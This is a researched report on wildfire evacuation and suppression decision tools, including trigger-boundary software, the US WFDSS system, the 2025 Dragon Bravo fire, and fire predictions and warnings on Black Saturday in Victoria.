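PERIL, a free program that Mitchell and colleagues published in 2023, calculates trigger boundaries. They applied it to Swinley Forest in England and Roxborough Park in Colorado. Mitchell explained in the Fire Science Show podcast episode *Trigger Boundaries with Harry Mitchell and Nick Kalogeropoulos* that each boundary came from one simulated fire and one evacuation. The evacuation time can also come from a real drill. The program includes a safety factor for errors in the fire or evacuation calculations.

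A safety factor covers uncertainty only if someone picks a large enough number. Kalogeropoulos, Mitchell and colleagues built a second version, k-PERIL, that repeats the calculation under many conditions. If 30 of 100 simulated boundaries enclose a hillside, a fire there has roughly a 30% chance of reaching the community before everyone is out. The estimate is reliable only if the simulated weather and traffic resemble those on the day. For Roxborough Park, the team also drew "uncertainty rosettes", which show the directions where changes in wind, fuel or evacuation move the boundary most.

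Officials still have to decide how much risk to accept. If they will tolerate only a 5% chance of ordering an evacuation too late, they have to order it while the fire is far away, and many of the fires that prompt an order will never reach the community.

Both versions of PERIL track only the main fire front. Mitchell and Kalogeropoulos said in the podcast that smoke and burning embers should count too, because they may make driving unsafe long before the front arrives. In Paradise, embers arrived 41 minutes before the front, so a boundary based on the front alone would have overstated the available time by at least that much.

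### When the fire starts inside the boundary

A trigger boundary can give enough warning only if the fire starts outside it. In *Toward Simulating Dire Wildfire Scenarios* (2021), Cova, Li and colleagues call a scenario "dire" when people need more time to get out than they have. They score it as d = e/l − 1, where e is the time still needed to evacuate and l is the time left before the fire arrives, so any scenario that scores above zero is dire.

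In one worked example, a fire at 1:00 p.m. is two miles from a community and moving at 1 mph, so it will arrive in two hours. Evacuation takes an hour and a half. The measure d is the time needed divided by the time available, minus 1, and a positive value means there isn't enough time. Here d = 1.5/2 − 1 = −0.25, and officials order everyone out. At 1:30 a gusting wind triples the fire's speed. The fire is now 1.5 miles away and will arrive in half an hour, but the evacuation needs another hour, so d = 1/0.5 − 1 = 1. The officials acted in time according to the forecast they had. To be safe, a trigger boundary has to allow for the strongest wind likely at any point in the evacuation, not only when the order is given.

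In Mati, a seaside settlement in Greece where 104 people died in a fire on July 23, 2018, the situation was dire from the start. In *Quantifying dire evacuations in case of wildfire using trigger boundaries*, Kalogeropoulos, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) simulated 500 fires to estimate how much time people had to evacuate. For the time they needed, the team took results from four evacuation simulations, which ranged from 57 to 89 minutes, and assumed that such times follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 75 minutes and a standard deviation of 6. Kalogeropoulos reports in *Avoiding Dire Wildfire Evacuations with Probabilistic Trigger Boundaries* that the fire advanced at an average of 35 meters a minute, with bursts of up to 110. At the average speed, it would cover about 2.6 km in 75 minutes.

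They compared the two times with a reliability index:

β = (mean time available − mean time needed) ÷ √(σ₁² + σ₂²),

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two times. Suppose people have 90 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and need 75, with a standard deviation of 6. Then β is 15 ÷ 20.9, or about 0.72. If both times follow normal distributions, there is a 76% chance that everyone gets out before the fire arrives. The researchers rescale β into a safety factor on which 1 means no risk of a dire evacuation and 0 means certainty of one. (PERIL's safety factor is different, since it simply multiplies the evacuation time.)

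At Mati, the factor was already well below 1 when someone first detected the fire, and it was close to zero by the time residents began leaving on their own. An immediate order would have given people a better chance but would probably still have come too late for some of them, which matters in the prosecutions of Greek officials. Kalogeropoulos blames late detection and poor roads for the lack of time.

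The evacuation part of this calculation is weak. A result of 57 minutes is three standard deviations below the assumed mean, so it should occur about once in 700 tries, yet one of just four studies produced it. The true uncertainty is probably greater than six minutes. The main finding likely still holds, because the margin was so small by the time people left.

### Planning for fires that leave no time

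In a fact sheet, NIST (2025) calls fires "no-notice" when they reach a community before officials can issue any notice or before people can leave safely. Few places have detailed plans for such fires. NIST's ESCAPE guidance (Maranghides and Link, revised March 2025) focuses on them and is meant mainly for communities of fewer than about 30,000 people.

Maranghides and Link add the time from ignition to the evacuation order to the time the evacuation takes, then compare the total with the time the fire needs to arrive. This method counts delays that a trigger boundary can leave out. In Paradise, those delays came to 108 minutes before the decision to evacuate the whole town. Maranghides and Link advise communities to use training and drills to measure how long they take to order an evacuation and to carry it out, since models are not yet good enough to replace a full evacuation drill.

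The times and likely fire speeds then define three zones around the community, each with its own planned response. The 2023 edition called them "trigger zones", but Maranghides and Link renamed them "decision zones" after hearing from first responders and emergency managers, because officials reassess a fire continuously rather than simply acting when it crosses a line.

Maranghides and Link prefer the simple method of fixed zones to a chain of simulations, whose errors compound. A small town can also draw up the zones without a modeling specialist. But fixed zones cannot adapt to the day's wind as a newly computed boundary can, so they have to be large enough for bad days and will cause more unnecessary evacuations on calm ones.

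If the fire will arrive before people can get out, officials need somewhere to send them. The 2025 edition introduces the "temporary fire refuge area", a place chosen in advance where people can shelter as a last resort. It is more carefully planned than the parking lots and meadows that crews improvise during a fire, but less strictly defined than a wildfire safety zone, which has a core 30 meters square and a surrounding gap whose width depends on the height of nearby vegetation. Improvised refuges helped save more than 1,200 people in the Camp Fire, according to Fire & Safety Journal Americas' *NIST releases new wildfire evacuation guidance for high-risk communities*. Maranghides and Link call sheltering at home hazardous at best and deadly at worst in communities with a lot of vegetation among the houses.

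### What a 95% guarantee covers

A prediction map can also fail by leaving out places that the fire will reach. Machine learning models typically give each pixel a probability of burning, and someone has to choose the probability at which a pixel counts as threatened. *Conformal Risk Control for Safety-Critical Wildfire Evacuation Mapping* (Dayan, 2026) tested three models that predict the next day's fire from terrain, weather, vegetation and the fire's present extent. With the usual cutoff of 50%, they flagged 7%, 39% and 72% of the pixels that burned. Only about 5% of all pixels burn, so a model can be right about most pixels by giving low probabilities almost everywhere.

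Conformal risk control sets the cutoff using past results. Dayan set aside about 2,800 map squares that the models had not trained on and ranked every burned pixel in them by predicted probability. If there were 1,000 burned pixels, the cutoff would go near the 50th lowest probability, so about 5% of them would fall below it.

For the most accurate model, the cutoff was 0.2%. Its map flagged about 15% of the land, about three times the area that burned. The least accurate model had to flag 63% of the land to catch a similar share of the fire. The method can therefore produce cautious maps even from a poor model, but far more people would have to evacuate.

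The guarantee is that the map should include at least 95% of the pixels that burn, averaged over many fires like the ones used to set the cutoff. On the test data, the three models missed between 5.2% and 5.9% of burned pixels, slightly more than the 5% target. The map may include far fewer than 95% in any one fire. In four examples that Dayan shows, the adjusted map caught 98%, 83%, 100% and 100%. The guarantee doesn't cover whether people have time to leave, because the models predict where the fire will be the next day, not the hour it will arrive.

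The mathematics also requires new fires to be "exchangeable" with the old ones, as if all the fires had been randomly split into two groups. Neighboring pixels already weaken this assumption because they tend to burn together, and an extreme fire could violate it completely. If a violent wind carried fire into a suburb where the model had put the chance of burning at 0.1%, the map would miss the whole suburb, because the cutoff is 0.2%. The guarantee does not limit how much of such a fire the map can miss. Dayan names new fire regimes, climate change and unfamiliar regions as possible causes of failure. The experiment did not test for them, because the training, calibration and test data all came from one set of US fires.

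Dayan also tried a map with three labels: safe, monitor and evacuate. It missed no burned pixels, but only because it labeled no land safe. The most accurate model labeled 95% of the land "monitor", so an official would learn almost nothing from the map about whom to move first.

### Use in live fires

It is unclear whether any agency has ordered an evacuation because a live fire crossed a computed boundary. The studies of Julian, Roxborough Park and Mati used planning scenarios or reconstructed a past fire.

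Researchers have tried to make these tools available to fire agencies. *An open-source software system for setting wildfire evacuation triggers* (Li, Cova and Dennison, 2015) describes free software for computing trigger boundaries. Northumberland County Council in England hosts Mitchell and Rein's 2019 slides on *PERIL* on its website, but this does not show that firefighters have used the program. Ronchi, Wahlqvist and colleagues write in *WUI-NITY 4* (2024) that existing evacuation models are mostly research tools that agencies cannot apply in practice, or commercial products with limited functions. Their own free platform, WUI-NITY, simulates fire, people on foot and traffic together. The 2024 version includes k-PERIL and a detailed user guide.

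Computed boundaries seem better suited to planning than to the first hour of a fire, when a commander may have no analyst and only a rough idea of where the fire's edge is. An analyst could compute them before the fire season for several wind directions, match them to roads and ridges, and give commanders a short list of landmarks. *Scenario-Based Wildfire Boundary-Threat Indexing* (Matey, de Callafon and Altintas, 2025) describes a related method that simulates a fire from each patch of land around a community and scores the patch by how soon the fire would reach the edge of the built-up area and how much of that edge it would affect. Planners could use the scores to refine trigger points or to decide where to clear vegetation first. The list of landmarks would need regular updates, since a new subdivision adds cars to the road and a recent burn can remove the grass that made one side of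 town dangerous.

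## The US federal decision support system for fire suppression since 2009

Since 2009, US federal agencies have used a web-based program, the Wildland Fire Decision Support System (WFDSS), to help managers choose a strategy for fighting a wildfire and record why they chose it. On federal land, the agency that manages the land makes this choice. It does not always try to put the fire out, because many forests benefit from occasional fire, and fighting one in steep, remote country can endanger crews for little gain. How hard crews fight a fire in its first days also affects how long a nearby community has before people must leave.

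The Department of the Interior's *2025 Dragon Bravo Fire Significant Wildland Fire Review* (2026), an official study of a fire at the Grand Canyon, lists the main strategies:

- **Full suppression:** crews try to put out the whole fire, often because it threatens something valuable.
- **Confine and contain:** managers choose an area, and crews keep the fire inside it using natural or built barriers.
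- **Point or zone protection:** crews defend particular buildings or sites without trying to stop the whole fire.
- **Monitoring:** managers let the fire burn for its ecological benefits and watch that it stays within set boundaries.

### What WFDSS replaced and who approves a decision

Federal agencies had used formal aids to choose a wildfire strategy since the late 1970s. *Use of the Wildland Fire Decision Support System (WFDSS) for full suppression* (Fillmore and Paveglio, 2023) traces them to the Escaped Fire Situation Analysis, which the Forest Service developed after revising its fire policy in 1978. That analysis favored the strategy with the lowest "cost plus net value change" (the cost of firefighting plus the expected damage, minus any benefit from the fire). The Wildland Fire Situation Analysis replaced it after a 1995 policy review and gave managers more freedom, but it applied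 only to fires they meant to suppress. Fires they let burn for ecological reasons needed separate plans.

In 2005 a federal board commissioned a single online system, the Wildland Fire Decision Support System (WFDSS), to replace all the earlier ones. An early project briefing criticized the analysis process for having barely changed in nearly three decades. WFDSS was fully in place by September 2009, and every federal agency with wildfire duties now uses it.

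Federal policy requires a WFDSS decision when a fire outlasts the initial response, or when managers want to protect property and use the same fire to improve the land. The agency administrator, the official responsible for the land, must approve the decision. In a national forest this is usually the forest supervisor or a district ranger, and at the Grand Canyon in 2025 it was the park superintendent. Administrators rely heavily on advice from their fire staff. The incident commander then carries out the strategy and chooses the tactics.

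A WFDSS decision is not an evacuation order. However, managers can use it to map "management action points", which work much like trigger points.

*Exploring Adoption Success of the Wildland Fire Decision Support System* (Noble, 2019) describes what a decision must contain. Staff first draw a planning area on the map. The program then fills in the official land management objectives for that area and lists the known "values" inside it, such as homes, power lines and wildlife habitat. Staff rate how important these are, how likely the fire is to reach them and how much harm it could do. A second assessment adds practical matters, such as the danger to crews and the number of agencies involved, and recommends what level of management team the fire needs. The document must also include at least one objective and one action, an estimated final cost, an approver's name and a written rationale.

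If staff draw the planning area too small, the program can leave a threatened place out of the later risk ratings.

### How FSPro estimates the chance of burning

The program's main forecasting tool is FSPro, short for Fire Spread Probability. FSPro simulates hundreds or thousands of fires from the same starting perimeter, each with a different sequence of weather. It can use the official forecast for the first few days and then sample weather from years of station records. If the fire reaches a cabin in 150 of 1,000 simulations, the cabin's burn probability is 15%.

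That probability covers a set period, such as one or two weeks, and assumes that nobody fights the fire. It is more useful for choosing between strategies than for ordering an evacuation, because a 15% chance over two weeks doesn't show whether people need to leave tonight. It can also be low for a place that only a rare wind would threaten, since few of the simulated fires would include such a wind.

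The International Association of Wildland Fire (2013) published an FSPro map of Colorado's 2012 Waldo Canyon fire. The US Forest Service's *Wildland Fire Decision Support System (WFDSS)* explains that analysts can run some other fire models on a desktop computer, but FSPro runs only inside WFDSS. Developers therefore gave FSPro priority when they rebuilt the system. FSPro works in the new version but still has trouble retrieving weather data, according to the program's website (WFDSS, 2025).

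### Where a control line might hold

*WFDSS Next Gen Released March 2025* (Wildland Fire Management RD&A, 2025) describes three maps in the rebuilt system that help a commander decide where to stop a fire, which a burn probability doesn't show. The maps come from Risk Management Assistance, a federal effort to give fire managers better analysis.

The map of potential control locations shows where a fire line is likely to hold. Researchers produce it with a machine learning model trained on the edges of past fires, which often stopped at roads, rivers or ridges. The suppression difficulty index combines expected fire behavior with slope and access to show where crews would struggle. A third map shows snag hazard, the danger that dead standing trees will fall on firefighters. Using all three, a manager might choose a longer line along a road over a short one on a steep slope full of dead trees.

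A road that stops a fire on a calm day may fail to stop it in a strong wind. The US Forest Service's *Seven days ahead* (2026) describes research with managers at the Okanogan–Wenatchee National Forest in Washington State. The research maps how the chance of holding a fire line changes with the weather, up to a week in advance.

### Comparing two strategies

Suppose a fire is burning a few kilometers from a mountain village. Managers are choosing between full suppression, which would cost $6 million, and confine and contain, which would cost $2 million. The village would lose $100 million if it burned, and a power line would lose $5 million. A stretch of overgrown forest would gain $4 million, because a moderate fire would clear it out. Analysts estimate these chances of burning:

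| Place | Effect of burning | Chance under full suppression | Chance under confine and contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village | $100 million loss | 2% | 8% |
| Power line | $5 million loss | 5% | 30% |
| Overgrown forest | $4 million gain | 10% | 60% |

The expected cost of a strategy is the cost of firefighting plus each loss multiplied by its probability, minus each gain multiplied by its probability. In millions of dollars:

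Full suppression: 6 + (0.02 × 100) + (0.05 × 5) − (0.10 × 4) = 7.85

Confine and contain: 2 + (0.08 × 100) + (0.30 × 5) − (0.60 × 4) = 9.10

Full suppression has the lower expected cost by $1.25 million, even though the firefighting costs three times as much. But lowering the village's chance of burning under confine and contain by a few percentage points would reverse the result. At 5%, the expected cost of confine and contain would fall to $6.1 million, making it the cheaper strategy. The two strategies break even at 6.75%.

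The planning area matters even more. If staff left the village out of it, the totals would be $5.85 million for full suppression and $1.1 million for confine and contain. That omission alone would make the calculation strongly favor the second strategy.

FSPro can't supply the percentages in the table directly, because it assumes no firefighting. Someone has to estimate how much each strategy would reduce the risk. The control-line maps can help with that estimate but can't replace it. The sum also leaves out danger to residents and crews, which most managers would refuse to trade off against timber or power lines.

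Managers using WFDSS enter ratings and a written rationale, so they don't have to do this arithmetic. Fillmore and Paveglio cite research showing that the results of the earlier systems depended heavily on the judgment of whoever filled in the analysis. Other studies they cite found that managers often depart from expected values, for example by overcompensating for unlikely disasters, though some extra caution is reasonable when a village is at stake.

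### Do managers decide first and fill in the form afterward?

Interviews suggest that many managers use WFDSS mainly to record decisions. Noble interviewed 42 Forest Service employees in the Pacific Northwest. They liked many parts of the program but considered it most useful for documentation, and they often saw crews act in ways that had little connection with the recorded decision. They blamed slow outputs, a complicated design and the way the agencies had introduced the program.

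Official reviews had raised similar concerns. Noble quotes a 2014 review by the program's managers, who found that most objectives were so general that they "could apply to any fire in the country." An Interior Department report on the 2016 Chimney Tops 2 fire, which spread from Great Smoky Mountains National Park into Gatlinburg, Tennessee, concluded that decision support tools had apparently played a limited role. It cited "technical and cultural barriers" to using WFDSS.

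Fillmore and Paveglio interviewed 46 Forest Service employees in the Southwest in 2020 and found that the system had more influence on the decision itself. A group that typically included the administrator, fire staff, the incident commander and specialists such as biologists usually met within a day of the fire's start. The specialists valued the chance to point out what the fire might damage. Some interviewees thought that these conversations would happen anyway but that the required process made them more regular.

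The meetings could be quick. One administrator said that if a decision took more than two hours, "we're not doing something right." Others preferred to publish a basic decision first and improve it later, which is sensible when a fire is spreading, as long as someone does revise it.

Managers gave the program's recommendations less weight than the discussion. Experienced managers spoke openly of "gaming" the ratings to match their own judgment. Most administrators wanted to be able to override the recommended team level, but some people worried that if the fire went badly, investigators could trace the outcome to a manager's decision to ignore the program. A written rationale can help a manager defend a decision, although federal law already shields many such decisions from lawsuits.

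Fire models seem to play a similar supporting role. Fillmore and Paveglio summarize a 2020 study by Rapp and colleagues, which found that decision makers often used models to confirm what they already expected rather than to compare alternatives. This resembles recognition-primed decision making, which can work well because a manager who knows the forest may notice that a fuel map is out of date. But a manager who adjusts the ratings until they match an intuition can't use them to find out that the intuition is wrong.

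Few people can operate the program well. Interviewees in the Southwest called these experts "drivers" and often knew them by name. One said a large, complex national forest had perhaps two. In the Pacific Northwest, skilled users were often busy fighting the fire when colleagues needed them to help draft the decision. National data layers such as property boundaries were useful, but maps of archaeological and sensitive biological sites were often missing or outdated.

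Managers found WFDSS most useful for long fires that they were allowing to burn, because they had time to plan control lines and consider effects over several weeks. They found it less useful for suppression, where the strategy is usually simple. One interviewee who had commanded managed fires had never used it for suppression.

The newer risk maps may be easier to adopt. Users have mostly described them as easy to use, accurate and relevant. Training, trust in models and support from leaders all affect whether people adopt them. The Southwest Ecological Restoration Institutes' *Use of Risk Management Assistance During the 2021 Fire Season* (2023) surveyed administrators and incident teams to establish a baseline of how they used the maps and what obstacles they faced.

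These findings rest on what people said about their own decisions. In the Southwest study, the researchers contacted 110 eligible employees, and the 46 who replied may have had stronger views than the rest. Both interview studies covered only the Forest Service and an older version of the software. A more direct test would compare the times of WFDSS entries with the times when commanders gave the matching orders.

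### The 2025 Dragon Bravo fire

Lightning started the Dragon Bravo fire on July 4, 2025, on the remote North Rim of the Grand Canyon. Dense vegetation grew close to the developed area, which included a historic lodge, cabins and employee housing. On July 6 the park superintendent, who was also the agency administrator for the fire, issued a WFDSS decision to confine and contain it. Decisions on July 9 and 11 kept that strategy. The Department of the Interior found no record that anyone had reassessed whether the strategy could still work.

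On July 10 the park and its partners evacuated about 500 visitors from the North Rim because a different fire, the White Sage fire to the north, threatened to cut off Highway 67, their road out, according to Keable (2025), in *Grand Canyon National Park Updates*. The same day, the park posted on social media that Dragon Bravo was "no threat to public safety or the developed area," according to Firehouse's *How a 'Good Fire' in Grand Canyon, AZ, Exploded into Raging Inferno*. The wind changed on July 11, and less than 48 hours after the post, Dragon Bravo had destroyed about 70 buildings, including the lodge.

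The WFDSS planning area did not fully include the developed area, and the decisions did not explicitly prioritize protecting it. The fire passed the barriers managers had planned to use and crossed a road they had designated as a control line. A complexity assessment on July 11 suggested that the fire had outgrown local capacity, but it remained a Type 3 incident, the middle of five levels, until early on July 14. Managers ordered a larger team only after the fire had done major damage.

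Approvals for heavy machinery and fire retardant were also slow. The Associated Press' *Federal review blames leadership failures, poor communication for losses at Grand Canyon* (2026) reports that several days passed before retardant was used. The fire burned about 145,500 acres and cost $141 million to suppress. Crews fully contained it on September 29.

In a statement that July, reported in ABC15's *NPS defends the handling of Dragon Bravo Fire*, the Park Service initially blamed a sudden wind shift that far exceeded the forecast. If that is right, a single simulation using the official forecast would also have underestimated the fire. But probability maps are meant to account for weather beyond one forecast, and the reviewers concluded that managers had not readily used critical information and predictive tools.

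The reviewers judged that the most important causes lay in leadership, preparation and coordination, although they accepted that drought and extreme fire behavior had contributed. They also judged many of the problems foreseeable and preventable. Managers knew about the drought and the dense vegetation before the lightning struck. The wind may have driven the fire to the buildings quickly, but it was not the reason the planning area left out some of the developed area.

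The Park Service also said in July 2025 that the fire had been under "a full suppression strategy from the outset." The July 6 WFDSS decision and the park's posts from before the losses contradict this. Confusion may explain some of the discrepancy, since the reviewers found that staff used the terms for fire strategies inconsistently. The dated record let investigators check the later account, though only after the losses on the North Rim. The managers Noble interviewed were right about this benefit of keeping a dated record.

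Arizona's governor, Katie Hobbs, called for an investigation on July 13. She repeated the call in August after news reports that officials had not followed the park's fire plan, according to her office's *Governor Katie Hobbs Renews Calls For Investigation* (2025). The Interior Department's review was completed in August 2026 and became public in November.

The review warrants caution because the department oversees the Park Service and had already moved toward putting out all fires quickly by the time the review appeared. Two experts from the review team supported the recommendations but said the published report contained unattributed changes, according to Firehouse's *Report Changes Criticized by Two on Team Probing Grand Canyon Wildfire* (2026). Their complaint is a reason to be more careful with the report's judgments about causes than with the dates and contents of the WFDSS decisions.

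### WFDSS and the new Wildland Fire Service in 2026

The rebuilt WFDSS became the official record for federal wildfires on March 26, 2025, 100 days before the lightning strike at the Grand Canyon. Its developers expected more than 8,000 active users a year. The early version sent no reminders when a reassessment was due and did not check automatically whether a decision was complete, so users had to tick the boxes themselves. An update that September added the automatic check, which can confirm that a planning area has been drawn but not that it is in the right place. The update also allowed several officials to approve one decision, which helps when a fire crosses agency boundaries.

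Budget cuts then slowed development. The developers did not get money for new features and lost 80% of their development staff for the fiscal year that began in October 2025. They planned to keep the system running and fix bugs while looking for other ways to provide notifications, faster maps and better displays of fire model results.

As of November 2026, the WFDSS website still had no built-in reminders for approvers. It also carried a warning that incidents from roughly August 2025 to August 2026 would not open because of a broken data connection. The warning appears to apply to the training copy, and the developers expected the next release to fix the connection.

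Federal fire policy has changed more than the software. The Interior Department has created a Wildland Fire Service to bring its firefighting under one organization. Responding to the Dragon Bravo review, the service told the Associated Press that the department needed a "unified and aggressive approach" (Bryan, 2026, *Federal review faults leadership failures in Grand Canyon fire that destroyed lodge*). *'Full suppression'* (Associated Press, 2026) calls the focus on suppressing new fires a sharp reversal of a decades-long trend toward using fire to manage land.

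Supporters of the change can point to the North Rim, where a fire that managers had tried to confine destroyed a lodge. Critics can point out that putting out fires leaves fuel for later ones, and that aggressive firefighting can put more people in danger. *Trump administration seeks to stomp out all fires quickly* (Bellisle and Brown, 2026) describes the policy as previously discredited and reports that the deaths of three firefighters in Colorado drew attention to it. *The Trump administration upended how we fight wildfires* (The Colorado Sun, 2026) notes that the West then had its worst fire season in years. One season cannot show whether the policy made things worse, because drought and decades of earlier suppression had already filled the forests with dry fuel.

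If full suppression becomes the default, managers will have fewer strategies to weigh in WFDSS and will use it mostly for the kind of fire where the interviewees found it least helpful. They will still have to decide where to build control lines, how many crews to order and which buildings to defend first. At the Grand Canyon, managers did not order enough firefighters in time, although more were available elsewhere in the country.

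## Fire simulators and public warnings in Australia since Black Saturday

On February 7, 2009, which Australians call Black Saturday, bushfires killed 173 people in the state of Victoria. The Kilmore East fire killed 119 of them. It began just before noon when a power line failed, and it ran southeast toward small towns north of Melbourne. That afternoon, fire specialists in two control centers predicted where it would go, but their predictions did not become timely warnings. The Victorian Bushfires Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the disaster, reconstructed why in *The Kilmore East Fire*.

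### Two predictions of the Kilmore East fire

The first prediction came from Kangaroo Ground, a fully staffed control center about 50 km south of Kilmore. At about 2:40 p.m. its deputy incident controller, Rocky Barca, predicted that the fire would reach Kinglake, Strathewen, St Andrews, Steels Creek, Flowerdale, Humevale and the surrounding area. He could not reach the officers responsible for the fire, so he asked his own staff to draft an alert, which they had done by 3:02 p.m. The commission later called the alert accurate and timely, but nobody released it. Only the control center in Kilmore, which was in charge of the fire, could authorize public warnings about it.

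The draft was narrower than Barca's prediction. It named 16 communities, including Kinglake and Strathewen, but left out Steels Creek, Humevale and Flowerdale, where 17 people died.

The Kilmore center was poorly prepared to warn anyone. The state had designated it as a center for major fires, but the region had assigned it no staff. An officer without the top qualification took over at 1:05 p.m. and had to build a team as people arrived. His fully qualified replacement arrived at 4:30 p.m. Between 1:00 p.m. that day and noon the next, 339 of 530 calls to the center failed. Staff at Kangaroo Ground called 14 times between 1:54 and 5:35 p.m. without getting through.

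The two centers spoke at around 4:00 p.m., but the Kilmore controller told the commission that nobody mentioned the drafted warnings. Kissane reported in *Black Saturday*, a story for the Melbourne newspaper The Age, that Barca's log for 4:00 p.m. reads "Kinglake needs threat message ASAP." Soon afterward Kangaroo Ground briefed the power company on the danger to its lines at Kinglake, while the town's residents and fire captains heard nothing.

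Staff at Kilmore prepared their own urgent message at 4:10 p.m., but the fax machine was not working. They emailed it through another office, and it reached the state's coordination center in Melbourne about 25 minutes later. A fire officer read it once on ABC radio, Kissane reports, but nobody put it on the fire service's website. Jason Lawrence, the controller at Kangaroo Ground, broke procedure and released a warning himself at 5:20 p.m., 2 hours and 18 minutes after his team had finished its first draft. By 5:45 p.m. embers were falling heavily on Kinglake.

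An alert at 3:02 p.m. could have given many people in Kinglake about two hours. Strathewen would have had much less time, because spot fires developed there between 3:30 and 5:30 p.m., and some people who left late might have driven into them. Under Victoria's "stay or go" policy, residents chose whether to defend their homes or leave early. A warning at 3:02 would have given them the information they needed to make that choice, without ordering them to evacuate. Firefighters could not have stopped the front. In *Fires Royal Commission*, Kissane reported that Kevin Tolhurst, a fire behavior expert at the University of Melbourne, said crews can directly attack fires of up to 4,000 kilowatts per meter of front. Some of that day's fires reached 150,000 kilowatts per meter.

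The second prediction came from the coordination center in Melbourne. A fire behavior expert there produced a map in the early afternoon that accurately forecast the fires' paths, but officials favored reports from the field, according to Insurance News' *Victorian bushfires royal commission hearings begin*. An encyclopedia article, *2009 Victorian Bushfires Royal Commission*, credits the map to Tolhurst and his team. The commission found that the center never gave its prediction maps to Kilmore. Kilmore's information officer, who spent much of the afternoon in another town, also had no access to predictions.

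Senior officials in the same building as the mapmakers did not use the maps. Russell Rees, chief officer of the Country Fire Authority (CFA), Victoria's largely volunteer fire service, did not know about the early-afternoon map. Insurance News' *Black Saturday compared to wartime bombings* reported that the CFA's state duty officer had access to predictions but did not see them. In the Victorian Bushfires Royal Commission's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2009), Rees describes drawing rough circles on a wall map of the state and working out in his head where the Kilmore fire might go. Asked whether he needed a prediction to deploy resources, he replied, "I felt I had enough knowledge to do that."

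Rees argued that his job was to manage resources across the state and that local controllers handled individual fires. But the local controllers at Kilmore did not have the maps, so no one with the power to warn the public was using them. Rees was judging from experience, like the commanders in Klein's studies, but he was far from the fire and relied on information that reached him late.

The Bunyip fire, elsewhere in Victoria, had been burning for several days. On February 6, its incident controller briefed another agency on the predictions, and its management team then met the other organizations involved, according to evidence before the Victorian Bushfires Royal Commission. At Kilmore East, less than three hours passed between ignition and Barca's prediction, too little time to start building such relationships.

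The Victorian Bushfires Royal Commission published its *Interim Report* in August 2009 so that agencies could act before the next fire season. According to Kissane, its main recommendations on the Kilmore failures were that any controller with the top qualification should be able to release a warning when the designated controller is unavailable, and that the CFA's chief officer should be responsible for public warnings. Senior officers should also check before a dangerous day that control centers are staffed. The predictions already contained enough information to warn people, so none of these measures required a better fire model.

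### Analysts and PHOENIX in Victoria

Victoria began formally training fire behavior analysts in 2007, and demand for their work grew after Black Saturday. By 2021 they worked with PHOENIX RapidFire, a fire simulator that runs automatically when someone enters a new ignition into the state's system. For *Established and emerging uses of predictive services in Victoria* (2021), Begg, Dwyer and colleagues interviewed four analysts and 21 officials who used their predictions, including incident controllers and public information officers.

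One state commander said the first automatic prediction arrived within about two to five minutes. This prediction shows whether houses lie in the fire's path, before an analyst has looked at it. Officials often set these early predictions aside because crews put out most fires during the first attack. They found predictions more useful once a fire had escaped, when analysts had better information to put into the model.

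Officials often preferred speed to precision. In a fast fire, one operations officer wanted a "rough and ready" prediction 15 minutes to an hour after asking for it. Some interviewees liked maps that analysts drew by hand on paper or a whiteboard. One planning officer thought a quick drawing conveyed uncertainty better than computer output.

Officials' trust in a prediction depended heavily on who had made it. They gave more weight to analysts who had fought fires and knew the area, and they asked local colleagues whether the predictions looked right. As with WFDSS, teams can use local knowledge to correct a bad forecast, but it can also lead them to reject a good one.

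The interviewees were mostly positive about the analysts, but a committee of analysts had helped the researchers choose whom to interview, and three of the four researchers had worked for emergency agencies.

### How an analyst turns a simulation into a warning area

The analyst starts by checking the simulation's inputs. Placing the ignition point in the wrong valley can make the whole prediction wrong, so some officials want the map to show how confident the analyst is in that location. The analyst then uses reports from crews to update the fire's edge and the weather, and asks the incident team where they expect the fire to escape.

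A controller may then ask for scenarios, such as the worst plausible case or what would happen if the fire crossed a particular control line. The output usually includes isochrones, lines that show the fire front's predicted position after, for example, 3, 6 and 12 hours. The analyst marks the time on the map, because an hour-old prediction may start from an outdated fire edge.

Wind changes are especially important in southeastern Australia. Suppose a northwesterly wind has driven a fire into a strip 15 km long and 3 km wide. If the wind holds, the 3 km head will burn another 24 square kilometers as it advances 8 km, but if the wind swings to the southwest, the 15 km flank becomes the front and the same advance burns 120 square kilometers. A warning area that covers only the towns ahead of the original head will leave out most of the people in danger. This happened at Kilmore East, where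 the commission found that the warnings did not account for a southwesterly change that drove the fire's long eastern flank into one town after another.

A public information officer then uses the prediction to draw the warning polygon, the outlined area that residents see on the state's VicEmergency app. The officer may trim the predicted area, because a worst-case simulation can cover far more land than the area where people need to act now. In the example above, people along the flank would need a warning before the wind changed, even though the fire was still moving past them. The incident controller approves the warning and its level under the Australian Warning System, the national scheme of common warning levels.

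Agencies did not follow these steps consistently. The public information officers told Begg and colleagues that predictions informed their polygons, but other participants said warnings made only limited use of analysts' advice. One officer recalled that during the 2019–20 season, local control centers issued warnings without really looking at what was happening around them. A resident between two fires could see polygons that did not fit together, even if each one made sense on its own. The same officer wanted someone with a "bird's eye view" to coordinate them.

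Australia's fire danger ratings also use fire behavior models, according to the *Fire Behaviour Index Technical Guide* (2023), but they describe how dangerous a fire would be if one started. The models produce an index from 0 to over 100 for each patch of land. Forest Fire Management Victoria's *Common Datasets* explains that a weather district's rating for the day depends on the highest index that at least 10% of the district reaches. If a tenth of a district reaches 60 and the rest stays at 30, the rating is based on 60. The ratings cannot show which town a fire will reach, but they help agencies decide where to place staff before a fire starts, as was needed at Kilmore on the morning of Black Saturday.

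### How far off are the predictions?

The interviews measured confidence in the predictions, not their accuracy. One analyst told Begg and colleagues that it was hard to learn from forecasts that nobody checked afterward, because even a correct one might have been right for the wrong reason. The researchers recommended reviews at the end of each shift, incident and season, and noted that Victoria's agencies had no formal process for them. Without records from such reviews, an official cannot tell a controller how often PHOENIX misplaces the fire front by several kilometers.

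A useful check of a fire forecast measures the land it missed, the land it wrongly included and the error in arrival time. Suppose a map shows 100 square kilometers burning by evening, but the fire burns 80, of which 60 are on the map. The forecast caught 75% of the burned land, missed 20 square kilometers and wrongly included 40. The missed land matters most for public safety because its residents may have had no warning. An error in arrival time could also lead to deaths, even if the map shows the burned area correctly, for example if it predicts that the fire will reach a town at 5:00 p.m. and the fire arrives at 3:00.

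Firefighting makes it harder to compare predictions with actual fires. Some interviewees wanted predictions to include its effects. If a simulation leaves them out and crews stop the fire at a road, a good forecast of the unfought fire will look like a false alarm. Comparing only the fires that crews could not stop would avoid this problem, but it would provide little evidence about ordinary days.

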